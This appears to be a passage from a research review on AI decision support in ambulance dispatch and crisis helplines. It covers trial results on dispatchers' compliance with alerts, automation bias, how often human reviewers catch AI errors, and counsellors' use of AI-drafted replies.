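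The researchers judged the decisions by the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals and ambulance services calculate from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. The model had not been trained to predict this score. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score turned out to be worst, or if the patients' scores tied.

Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3 percent with the risk scores and 62.5 percent without them, or about one more correct choice in every 17. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.63. The lower end of that interval, 1.00, would mean the scores made no difference.

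Random choice would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time, because there were usually only two or three patients and ties counted as correct. Dispatchers working without the scores beat chance by less than 7 percentage points. This may be because patients are hard to compare over the telephone, or because vital signs capture only part of how urgently a patient needs an ambulance.

Unlike the Copenhagen alerts, the scores clearly changed what dispatchers did. When dispatchers could see the scores, they sent the first ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 80.9 percent of situations, compared with 54.0 percent when they could not. The researchers estimate that 72.2 percent of choices would have been correct if dispatchers had always followed the scores, for an odds ratio of 1.56.

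| | Copenhagen: flagged arrests recognised | Sweden: first ambulance to the sicker patient |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Not applicable | 55.7% |
| Dispatcher alone | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Dispatcher with AI advice | 93.1% | 68.3% |
| Every recommendation followed (estimate) | 100%, since the trial analysed only arrests the model had flagged | 72.2% |

In Sweden, dispatchers obtained about 60 percent of the gain that following every recommendation would have brought. The estimate for full compliance is tentative because the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Dispatchers who departed from the score may also have had a good reason, such as a patient's severe pain, which the vital signs do not measure.

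The scores seem to have sped up decisions. The median time from pressing the button to sending an ambulance was 96 seconds with the scores and 202 seconds without them. For the patient who got the first ambulance, the median time to dispatch was 29 minutes with the scores and 32 minutes without them. This analysis was also unplanned.

The main result is fragile. The researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed to include the study in a doctoral thesis. Some vital signs were missing, and changing the random numbers used to fill the gaps could change whether the result was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

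The groups were also uneven, with 660 situations in the group with scores and 585 in the control group. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers in the control group tried again to get a score. They had written code to catch repeated attempts, and 200 of the 350 attempts they excluded had first gone to the control group. This weakens the trial, but it also suggests some dispatchers wanted the advice.

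### Why dispatchers pass over correct advice

Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 cardiac arrests for which they saw an alert, though they would probably have recognised most of them anyway. They failed to benefit from the other 22 correct alerts and from the model's 20-second lead. These results support a narrower claim than that of Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), who write in *To explain or not to explain?* that the dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers failed to benefit, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

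False alarms are the most obvious explanation. About 18 percent of the alerts were right, but that figure includes arrests that dispatchers had recognised on their own. By the trial's estimate, following every alert would have changed the outcome for 54 patients in cardiac arrest and 1,519 who were not. So when dispatchers disagreed with an alert, it was right about once in 29 times, and they were usually correct to ignore it.

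Dispatchers also had little chance to learn when to trust the alerts. There were about 65 dispatchers, and each would have seen an average of 40 alerts in 16 months, of which about 33 were false. They missed only 22 arrests despite an alert, so at least 43 of the 65 never had such a case. Those who did might not have found out, because ambulance crews had no structured way to report back.

Timing may have played a part. On average, the alert appeared well over a minute into the conversation, by which time the dispatcher could have formed her own view. She may also feel she has no time to go back over earlier questions. Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) found in *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* that Norwegian dispatchers felt compelled to keep calls short because of their workload and a requirement to answer 90 percent of emergency calls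 within 10 seconds. Their study was not about AI, but dispatchers would face the same pressure if an alert prompted them to ask more questions.

The Copenhagen alert gave no reason or level of confidence. Amann and colleagues argue that the dispatcher could only obey or ignore it, not weigh it against what she had heard. They doubt that such a system should be called decision support. If it had highlighted the phrases that triggered the alert, she might have noticed one she had dismissed, or seen that the software was relying on something irrelevant.

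How managers introduced the tool may matter too. The lead researcher presented it at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training, and most dispatchers saw an alert during a one-month pilot before the trial. Blomberg and colleagues later concluded that they should have provided more education. Zicari and colleagues wonder whether dispatchers saw the tool as a check on their competence. They also ask whether the alert was too easy to overlook, perhaps because the dispatchers had helped design it and did not want to feel pressured to follow it.

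The Swedish trial avoided several of these problems. Dispatchers asked for the advice when they were ready to use it, had to choose one of the patients anyway, and did not need an extra ambulance to follow the recommendation. These differences may explain why they followed the advice more often, but the two trials tested different tools for different tasks, so comparing them cannot prove it.

Only one of the proposed remedies, showing dispatchers how confident the model is, has been tested directly in a trial. MADLAD used red and orange markings to show confidence, and these were informative, since the marked patient had the worst vital signs, or tied for them, in 78.5 percent of high-confidence recommendations and 67.4 percent of low-confidence ones. But dispatchers followed the two kinds at almost the same rate, 81.7 and 80.3 percent. They apparently paid little attention to the colours,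 even though following the high-confidence recommendations and using their own judgement for the rest would have made 71.8 percent of their choices correct, nearly as many as following every recommendation.

Familiarity with the AI did not help either. Compliance in Sweden did not change significantly from month to month over almost four years, and dispatchers in the control group did not become more accurate from seeing scores on other occasions.

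No trial has yet tested giving dispatchers explanations of the AI's advice. Amann and colleagues favour explanations that are accurate and easy to understand, but also cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a model and made its mistakes harder to notice. The usual methods of generating explanations only approximate how a complex model reached its output, so an explanation may be plausible but wrong. Dispatchers also have little time to read explanations during a cardiac arrest call.

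The Copenhagen researchers recommend better specificity, which would address the problem more directly, but no trial has compared a tool that raises few false alarms with one that raises many. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes plans to interview people in and around the Welsh Ambulance Service about the safety of cardiac arrest alerts. Similar interviews with Copenhagen's dispatchers might have shown which of the explanations was right. Instead, the Copenhagen service put its system into routine use in autumn 2020, a few months before the researchers published the trial.

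### What the other studies add

Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency medical dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only the Copenhagen and MADLAD trials were randomised. In 11 of the others, researchers built a model and tested it on existing records. None of them tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether its predicted risks matched how often patients had the condition. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (2026), a broader review, also found few studies that followed dispatch tools forward in time.

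Even when tested on old records, software does not always outperform people. In the review by Lee and colleagues, a model by Chin and colleagues was slightly less accurate than dispatchers (75.0 percent against 76.8 percent). A model by Wang and colleagues was more accurate overall than call-centre specialists and overestimated the urgency of fewer cases, but it underestimated urgency in 8.1 percent of cases, compared with 6.7 percent for the specialists. Underestimating urgency is the error most likely to harm a patient, and a single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

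The Copenhagen model dates from 2018. Speech recognition and language models have improved a lot since then, so a newer system might well raise fewer false alarms. Only two of the 18 studies used large language models as their main method, and both relied on simulated calls or scenarios. There is no trial evidence on whether dispatchers follow such a system's advice.

Researchers have also built models to recognise other emergencies, including sepsis, heart attacks and strokes. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 2,980 recorded calls to the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. The model combined the call transcript with the patient's hospital and prescription records. Its sensitivity was 80.6 percent, its specificity 79.6 percent and its positive predictive value 54.1 percent.

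The last figure is far higher than Copenhagen's 18 percent only because the researchers deliberately included many strokes, which made up 23 percent of the sample. Bergen handles about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and the study identified 1,164 stroke patients over two years, so strokes account for about 1 percent of calls. At that rate, the model would correctly flag about 450 strokes a year and raise more than 11,000 false alarms, or about 31 a day, giving a positive predictive value of about 4 percent. Iversen and colleagues warn that the published value is probably too high and have not yet tuned the model's threshold.

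The study's results are more encouraging for calls that staff had misjudged. The model recognised 9 of 14 strokes that the centre had missed, 6 from the transcript alone and 3 with the patient's records. It also ruled out stroke in 9 of 41 cases where staff had wrongly suspected one. These numbers are too small to establish a rate, but they suggest that advice could be most useful when it corrects dispatchers, rather than mostly confirming what they already suspect.

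Iversen and colleagues did not compare their model with the call handlers because researchers have usually counted a stroke as recognised only if the handler entered the code for stroke, which can miss strokes that handlers recognised. When the Norwegian team used a revised method that did not rely on the codes alone, the handlers' measured sensitivity rose from 63.4 to 76.8 percent. An earlier Danish model recognised 63.0 percent of strokes, compared with 52.7 percent for call handlers, as Medical Xpress (2023) reported. That 10-point advantage is smaller than the 13-point rise that came from changing how the Norwegian handlers' recognition was counted.

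## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

People who review an AI system's output catch some of its mistakes and miss many. In experiments, doctors who saw wrong advice often adopted it, even when they had AI training or years of practice. Staff on a real child-abuse hotline did better than these doctors when a fault corrupted their software's risk scores, probably because they could also look up the records behind the scores.

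A counsellor may send an AI-drafted reply that contains bad advice, or may overlook a suicidal texter because the software raised no alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that psychologists call the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. Both come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained this bias as a problem of attention. People are most likely to skip their own checks when they already have a lot to think about.

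### How many errors get through

When a human must approve each output, a simple formula gives the number of errors that reach callers:

errors that get through = number of outputs × AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

In a hypothetical example where software drafts 10,000 replies and 2 percent are wrong, reviewers face 200 wrong drafts. They miss 40 if they catch 80 percent of them, and 140 if they catch 30 percent.

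More accurate software can let more errors through if reviewers become less careful because they seldom see a mistake. Suppose the old version gets 2 percent of 10,000 drafts wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors, so 40 get through. If a new version gets only 1 percent wrong but reviewers catch only 30 percent of the errors, 70 get through. At that catch rate, the new version's error rate would have to fall to about 0.57 percent to let through as few errors as the old one.

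The formula counts every error equally, although a clumsy phrase matters far less than a reply that encourages suicide. A helpline would need to measure separately how often reviewers catch the most dangerous errors.

### When a second look adds little

When software and a reviewer each miss 10 percent of dangerous contacts, together they miss 1 percent only if the reviewer looks at every contact and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. In the invented example below, the software fails to flag 100 of 1,000 dangerous contacts.

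| Arrangement | Dangerous contacts missed |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 |
| Reviewer checks every contact and misses 10% of those the software missed | 10 |
| Reviewer checks every contact but misses half of those the software missed | 50 |
| Reviewer checks only flagged contacts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real dangers among them | 145 |

A reviewer who sees only flagged contacts cannot find any of the 100 that the software missed. She can remove false alarms, which may be valuable, but each real danger she dismisses adds to the number missed.

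Reviewers and software often miss the same cases because they rely on the same evidence. A texter who plays down his suicidal thoughts can mislead both. In Copenhagen, emergency dispatchers tended to miss the same cardiac arrests as the model that advised them.

### Wrong advice on hotlines

The experiment closest to crisis-line work is in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as white or African-American and whether it identified him as Muslim.

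Participants who had no AI advice showed no significant bias. Others received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the advice was a direct instruction, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The advice influenced non-experts at least as much.

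The bias disappeared when the same model only flagged a call for "risk of violence" and left the choice of action to the participant. But clinicians seem to have avoided the harm by ignoring the flags, since a biased flag did not make them more likely to call the police. They did respond to flags from an unbiased model, though less strongly than to its recommendations. A helpline that replaces recommendations with flags may therefore avoid the harm of bad advice but lose some of the benefit of good advice.

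A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided evidence from a real line. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and staff decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, it introduced software that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. For a time, faulty database queries made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those they should have seen.

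Staff often made the right decision despite a wrong score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. They seem to have had good reason, because the agency opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations in that range.

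Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. When a score was above a certain level, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 percent of all reports the software scored above that level, and 57 percent of those it scored there by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could consult the original records, which the fault did not affect, and had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. Staff who have always had a score might do worse, and a counsellor who has only a risk score and a one-word greeting might too. The study was also retrospective, and most displayed scores were close to the correct ones.

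Distrusting AI does not by itself help people find its errors. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists read a hypothetical depressed patient's notes and a summary of them. They rated the summary lower if they believed AI had written it, whether or not it was accurate.

### Wrong advice to doctors

There is more evidence from medicine, where researchers have recently begun planting errors in the output of large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

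Half the doctors received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors whose suggestions contained no planted errors. Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average drop.

No group worked without AI, so some of that gap may be due to good advice helping the comparison group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a no-AI baseline. Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

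*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes that the AI made by itself. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions and could change their answers after seeing the AI's answers and cited sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times, or 65 percent. When a cited source seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians kept the right one in 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when no source did.

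Even 65 percent overstates how well physicians caught errors, because it leaves out the cases where their first answer was also wrong. The published counts imply that the software was wrong in 92 decisions. In 44 of these, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none of the 44 ended with the right answer. Physicians therefore finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions, or 34 percent. Their first answers, given before they saw the software's, were wrong in 48 percent of the decisions where the software was wrong but only 27 percent of the rest, so the questions that were hard for the software were also harder for them.

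Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

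Those suggestions were wrong far more often than a good tool's would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in 12 of those. They may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, since some might have made the same mistake without AI. But the trial shows that a low error rate can keep the total harm small even if reviewers are fallible.

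### How far the medical results apply to helplines

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language-model advice have used written cases. A helpline worker, however, has to check advice while somebody is talking or waiting for a reply. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. Jamtli and colleagues found that dispatchers in Oslo spent a median of 55 seconds assessing patients whose strokes they missed.

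*The humanitarian AI paradox*, which concerns mental health support in humanitarian emergencies, warns that automation bias may increase under time pressure and among workers who are not specialists. Helpline staff work under time pressure, and many crisis lines rely on volunteers. This suggests that helpline staff would catch fewer errors than the doctors did.

However, unlike someone reading a written case, a counsellor can ask the person a question. A counsellor may also grow wary after seeing the AI make mistakes. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) tested AI tools in email counselling and found that errors quickly undermined counsellors' trust in the tools. Such wariness could help counsellors catch the next error, but could also lead them to ignore good suggestions.

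The medical trials are therefore good evidence that human approval lets some errors through, but not of how many would get through on a helpline. Even a study of a large deployment may not provide that number. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines an Indian crisis line where counsellors approve AI drafts before sending them. It analyses how counsellors edited the drafts, but not what share of harmful drafts they stopped.

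### Why watching is harder than approving

Having to approve each draft gives a counsellor a definite moment to check it, which a supervisor lacks when she watches AI conduct conversations on its own. If her attention slips, the conversation continues unchecked.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to monitor the machine and handle whatever the designers could not automate. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. When something unusual goes wrong, operators who are out of practice have to take over a task that demands more skill than normal operation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems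 may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

The less often a helpline's AI fails, the less practice a supervisor gets at noticing its failures. Suppose one AI conversation in 500 needs a human to take over, and a supervisor oversees 50 per shift. She would have to intervene about once every ten shifts, and during the other nine she would learn that nothing goes wrong when she stops paying close attention.

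A reviewer who watches several conversations at once will see some messages late, even if her attention never lapses. If she checks 20 conversations in turn for 30 seconds each, a full round takes ten minutes. A dangerous message arriving at a random moment would wait about five minutes on average before she saw it. An alert could direct her to the right conversation sooner, but she would again depend on software to detect the danger.

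A supervisor who notices a problem still has to understand it. Bainbridge wrote that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor taking over from a voice agent may have a few seconds to find out what the caller and the AI have said and whether anyone is in immediate danger, while the caller waits. If the AI has already given harmful advice, taking over can only limit the damage.

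### Do people and AI do better together?

A human reviewer can also make results worse by overruling software that was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. It compares results across different tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

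On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better at the task than AI (g = 0.46), but when AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below that of the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study in the analysis illustrate the difference:

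| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human review would be most useful on tasks that staff already do well without the AI.

Combining people and AI reduced performance when participants chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but not when they created something such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). On a helpline, ranking the queue resembles choosing between fixed options, while drafting a reply resembles creating a text.

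These experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. The losses also varied over time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. In October 2026, the same team published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered only generative AI. They used AI agents to search for and analyse the studies, and included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

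A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, gave doctors AI advice either before or after they had formed their own opinion. In both cases, the doctors diagnosed better than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI did alone.

These analyses compare average performance, which does not show whether a person prevented a rare but disastrous error, so they are not sufficient reason to remove the human reviewer wherever AI scores higher. They do mean that a helpline should test its staff, its software and the two together on the same contacts. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. On a helpline, software could transcribe the call and search past contacts while the counsellor assesses the risk. But this finding is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may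 have differed in other ways.

### What makes review better

One proposed remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public to judge whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a fictitious AI system that was wrong in one of three cases. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing its advice were correct, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged afterwards.

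The benefit of answering first mostly disappeared when participants then saw the AI's wrong advice and could reconsider. At that point, 43.2 percent gave the correct answer, compared with 34.2 percent of people who saw the AI's assessment first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few participants in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright. Judging by the counts, 67 of the 150 instead chose a "medium" probability of guilt, although the evidence pointed clearly one way. A similar compromise on a helpline could leave a suicidal person in the middle of the queue. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had also answered first, and they still gave up many correct answers.

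Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's advice might work better if the helpline kept their first judgement and sent disagreements to a second person. This would suit reviewing a decision to send police better than handling a cardiac arrest call, where delaying an alert could waste time. It also has a drawback when the AI is right. In the two cases with correct advice, 63.2 percent of those who saw the advice first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of those who judged without it.

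Another remedy is to show reviewers which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Dispatchers in the Swedish ambulance trial largely ignored a similar colour code, so the benefit may depend on the setting. It also depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

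A helpline could measure how often its counsellors catch the AI's mistakes by planting test cases. The drafting tool would occasionally show a counsellor a draft containing an error that staff had added deliberately, and block the draft if she tried to send it. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. If counsellors caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, because counsellors who catch obvious errors might still miss subtle ones.

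Such tests would also give staff immediate feedback, which they rarely get from real contacts. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 told participants the correct answers. Where participants saw AI explanations but never learned the correct answers, people working with AI did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.31). Where participants received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the results are a reason to test feedback but don't prove that it works.

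To find real emergencies that the software failed to flag, reviewers have to examine a sample of unflagged contacts, because planted drafts cannot reveal them. The sample must be large. Suppose 50 of 10,000 unflagged contacts were dangerous. A random sample of 200 would contain one on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none. Reviewers would need to read about 600 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They could find more by concentrating on contacts that scored just below the alert threshold, but they would then be more likely to miss dangerous contacts that scored far below it. The review comes too late for the person who made contact, unless staff can still reach them, but it can show that the threshold is too high.

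Limiting how many conversations each supervisor watches shortens the delay between checks. If each check takes 30 seconds, a supervisor can watch at most four conversations and still look at each one at least every two minutes. The limit would have to be lower if she also takes calls. It would not stop her attention from fading during a long, uneventful shift, so she would also need regular breaks or a change of task.

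## What does working with AI do to counsellors' workload and skill?

Most counsellors who use AI drafts say the drafts save them time and stress, but researchers have rarely measured either. A small randomised trial of a suggestion tool on the Dutch suicide prevention line found no gain in counsellors' confidence. No one yet knows whether counsellors who use AI get worse at working without it, because the best evidence on this kind of skill loss comes from studies of colonoscopy.

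### A drafting tool on an Indian crisis line

The largest study, by Pham and colleagues, examines a WhatsApp crisis line in India. Since March 2025, counsellors there have been able to request a draft reply at any point in a conversation. The draft appears in a separate panel, and the counsellor can send, edit or discard it. More than 200 counsellors have access to the tool, which the researchers call a copilot, and it has supported over a million messages.

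The researchers surveyed 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, and 56 replied. Of these, 45 (80.4 percent) agreed that it made them more efficient and 44 (78.6 percent) that it reduced their stress. All but one rated it helpful. The researchers also interviewed 20 counsellors and watched eight at work. One interviewee said that she tends to speed up and forget to be empathetic, and that reading the drafts reminds her. Another said that a draft drew her attention to the absence of a client's husband, which changed her whole view of the case.

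These answers probably make the copilot look better than it is. The survey went out in April and May 2025, within three months of the launch, and left out anyone who had tried the copilot and quickly given it up. The line's leaders also helped recruit participants, which may have discouraged criticism. The interviews, which deliberately included people who seldom or never used the copilot, brought out more doubts. For example, 11 of the 20 interviewees worried about losing skills, a concern few survey respondents raised.

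The messages are better evidence of how counsellors used the drafts. The study covers 94,209 messages by 108 counsellors over seven months. The researchers compared each draft with the final message using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording two texts share, and counted an edit as substantial if the score was 0.9 or lower. By this measure, counsellors substantially edited 27,778 messages, or 29.5 percent.

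The researchers excluded rejected drafts and messages with no substantial edits, but their wording does not make clear whether the other 70.5 percent includes the rejected drafts. If it doesn't, counsellors sent seven in ten drafts almost word for word; otherwise, the share was lower by an unknown amount. Even a high share wouldn't prove carelessness, since a good draft needs no editing and the study did not record how long counsellors spent reading.

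A language model sorted the edits into types, and one message could have several:

| Type of edit | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed an expression of empathy | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added an expression of empathy | 7.5% |

Counsellors cut expressions of empathy more than four times as often as they added them, although empathetic wording was the benefit they mentioned most in their own words. The most likely explanation is that the copilot suggested more sympathy than a reply needed, and counsellors kept what they liked. They often removed early questions so that they could build rapport and let the client lead. The table's categories do not show whether any deleted questions were about suicide. They also do not include correcting a mistake, so the table cannot be used to count the errors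 counsellors caught.

### Disagreement over high-risk conversations

Counsellors disagreed most about suicide and self-injury cases, where a bad reply could do the most harm. In the survey, 11 respondents said the copilot helped most in these cases, and 8 said it helped least. Critics mentioned the delay caused by editing its drafts and its limited ability to detect suicidal thoughts.

Opinions also varied with experience:

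| Experience | Respondents | Reduces my stress | Helps me keep clients physically safe | Has improved my skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20 | 85% | 45% | 75% |
| 6 to 12 months | 13 | 69% | 85% | 77% |
| 1 to 3 years | 16 | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| Over 3 years | 7 | 57% | 86% | 57% |

The newest counsellors were much less likely than the others to believe the copilot helped keep clients safe. One of them, who talks to one client at a time, said she could write a better reply than the copilot in high-risk cases and didn't want to wait for it. A counsellor with over three years' experience, who often handles up to three clients at once, valued its suggestions for extra safety checks. The groups are small, though, and each person in the most experienced group accounts for 14 percentage points of its result.

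Pham and colleagues did not measure what happened to clients. They cite earlier work at the same helpline, where counselling with the copilot scored better on 23 measures of quality, but a better-written conversation may not make a suicidal person safer. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much time or stress the copilot saved.

### Two randomised trials

Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, used a comparison group to test a tool for the chat service of 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national line. The tool searched 3,816 past chats that help-seekers had rated positively, rather than writing new text. When a counsellor asked for help, it found the five moments most similar to the current conversation and showed what the earlier counsellors had written. The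 researchers disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would put the suggestions in their own words.

In a randomised trial, 27 counsellors had the tool and 21 worked as usual. After each shift, counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had been able to handle difficult situations. The average was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .36). A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 1 point worse with the tool to 0.3 points better. The interval would be wider if it accounted for counsellors rating several shifts each.

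The trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had wanted 74 counsellors, and 25 of the first 40 to sign up never completed a questionnaire. (The abstract gives 188 as the number of shifts that counsellors rated. According to the results, they completed 167 questionnaires, and 188 was the number of times they used the tool.)

The records of how counsellors used the tool are more informative. Of the 180 requests that could be analysed, only 64 came at a sensible moment. Many of the others came after the counsellor had replied or while the help-seeker was still typing. The researchers judged that the tool offered something useful in 53 of the 64 well-timed requests, and counsellors copied or adapted a suggestion in 36, a fifth of all the requests analysed. The researchers suspect that counsellors lacked trust in the tool or practice with it, and some were probably just trying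 it out.

Counsellors took an average of 43.8 seconds to reply in conversations where they used the tool, compared with 47.3 seconds in those where they didn't, but this difference was not significant either. Conversations with the tool lasted 66 minutes on average, compared with 52 without it. The tool may not have lengthened them, since counsellors chose when to use it and may have done so in the hardest conversations. In November 2024, Salmi was still investigating whether and how the line could introduce the tool, according to VU Amsterdam's *AI tool can help improve quality of 113 counselling* (2024).

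An older trial, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), found a clearer benefit, though in a much easier setting. It recruited 300 users of TalkLife, an online platform where untrained people support one another. Each wrote replies to ten old posts, and 139 of them could ask a program called HAILEY for sentences to add to their replies or to replace ones they had written.

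A separate model scored the replies for empathy from 0 to 6. The average was 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it, about 20 percent higher but still low on the scale. Other TalkLife users preferred the assisted replies 47 percent of the time and the unassisted ones 37 percent, and rated the rest equal. People who said they found it hard to write supportive replies gained most, from 1.25 to 1.74.

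The task took about 20 minutes, nobody in distress received the replies, and the researchers had filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm. The trial therefore shows that suggestions can help untrained people sound more empathetic, but not that trained crisis counsellors need this help. The trained counsellors in India mostly removed empathetic phrases. HAILEY also predates today's language models, which write much better, so its results are a poor guide to the quality of current drafts.

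### Summaries and data entry

After a conversation ends, a counsellor has to summarise it, categorise the caller's problems and fill in a form. Software can help with this at less risk to the caller, because the counselling is already over.

Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a test in Aselo, the organisation's contact-centre software for helplines. With one click, a counsellor gets a three-paragraph summary that she can edit. Counsellors rated about 60 percent of the summaries and marked 81 percent of those "very accurate", which is about half of all the summaries. Most complaints were about very short conversations, where three paragraphs made no sense.

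When counsellors used the AI summary feature, more chats took under 30 seconds of paperwork and fewer took over two minutes. Tech Matters calls the effect small but statistically significant, and does not report the average time saved. Counsellors had also asked to spend less time reviewing and correcting the AI's summaries.

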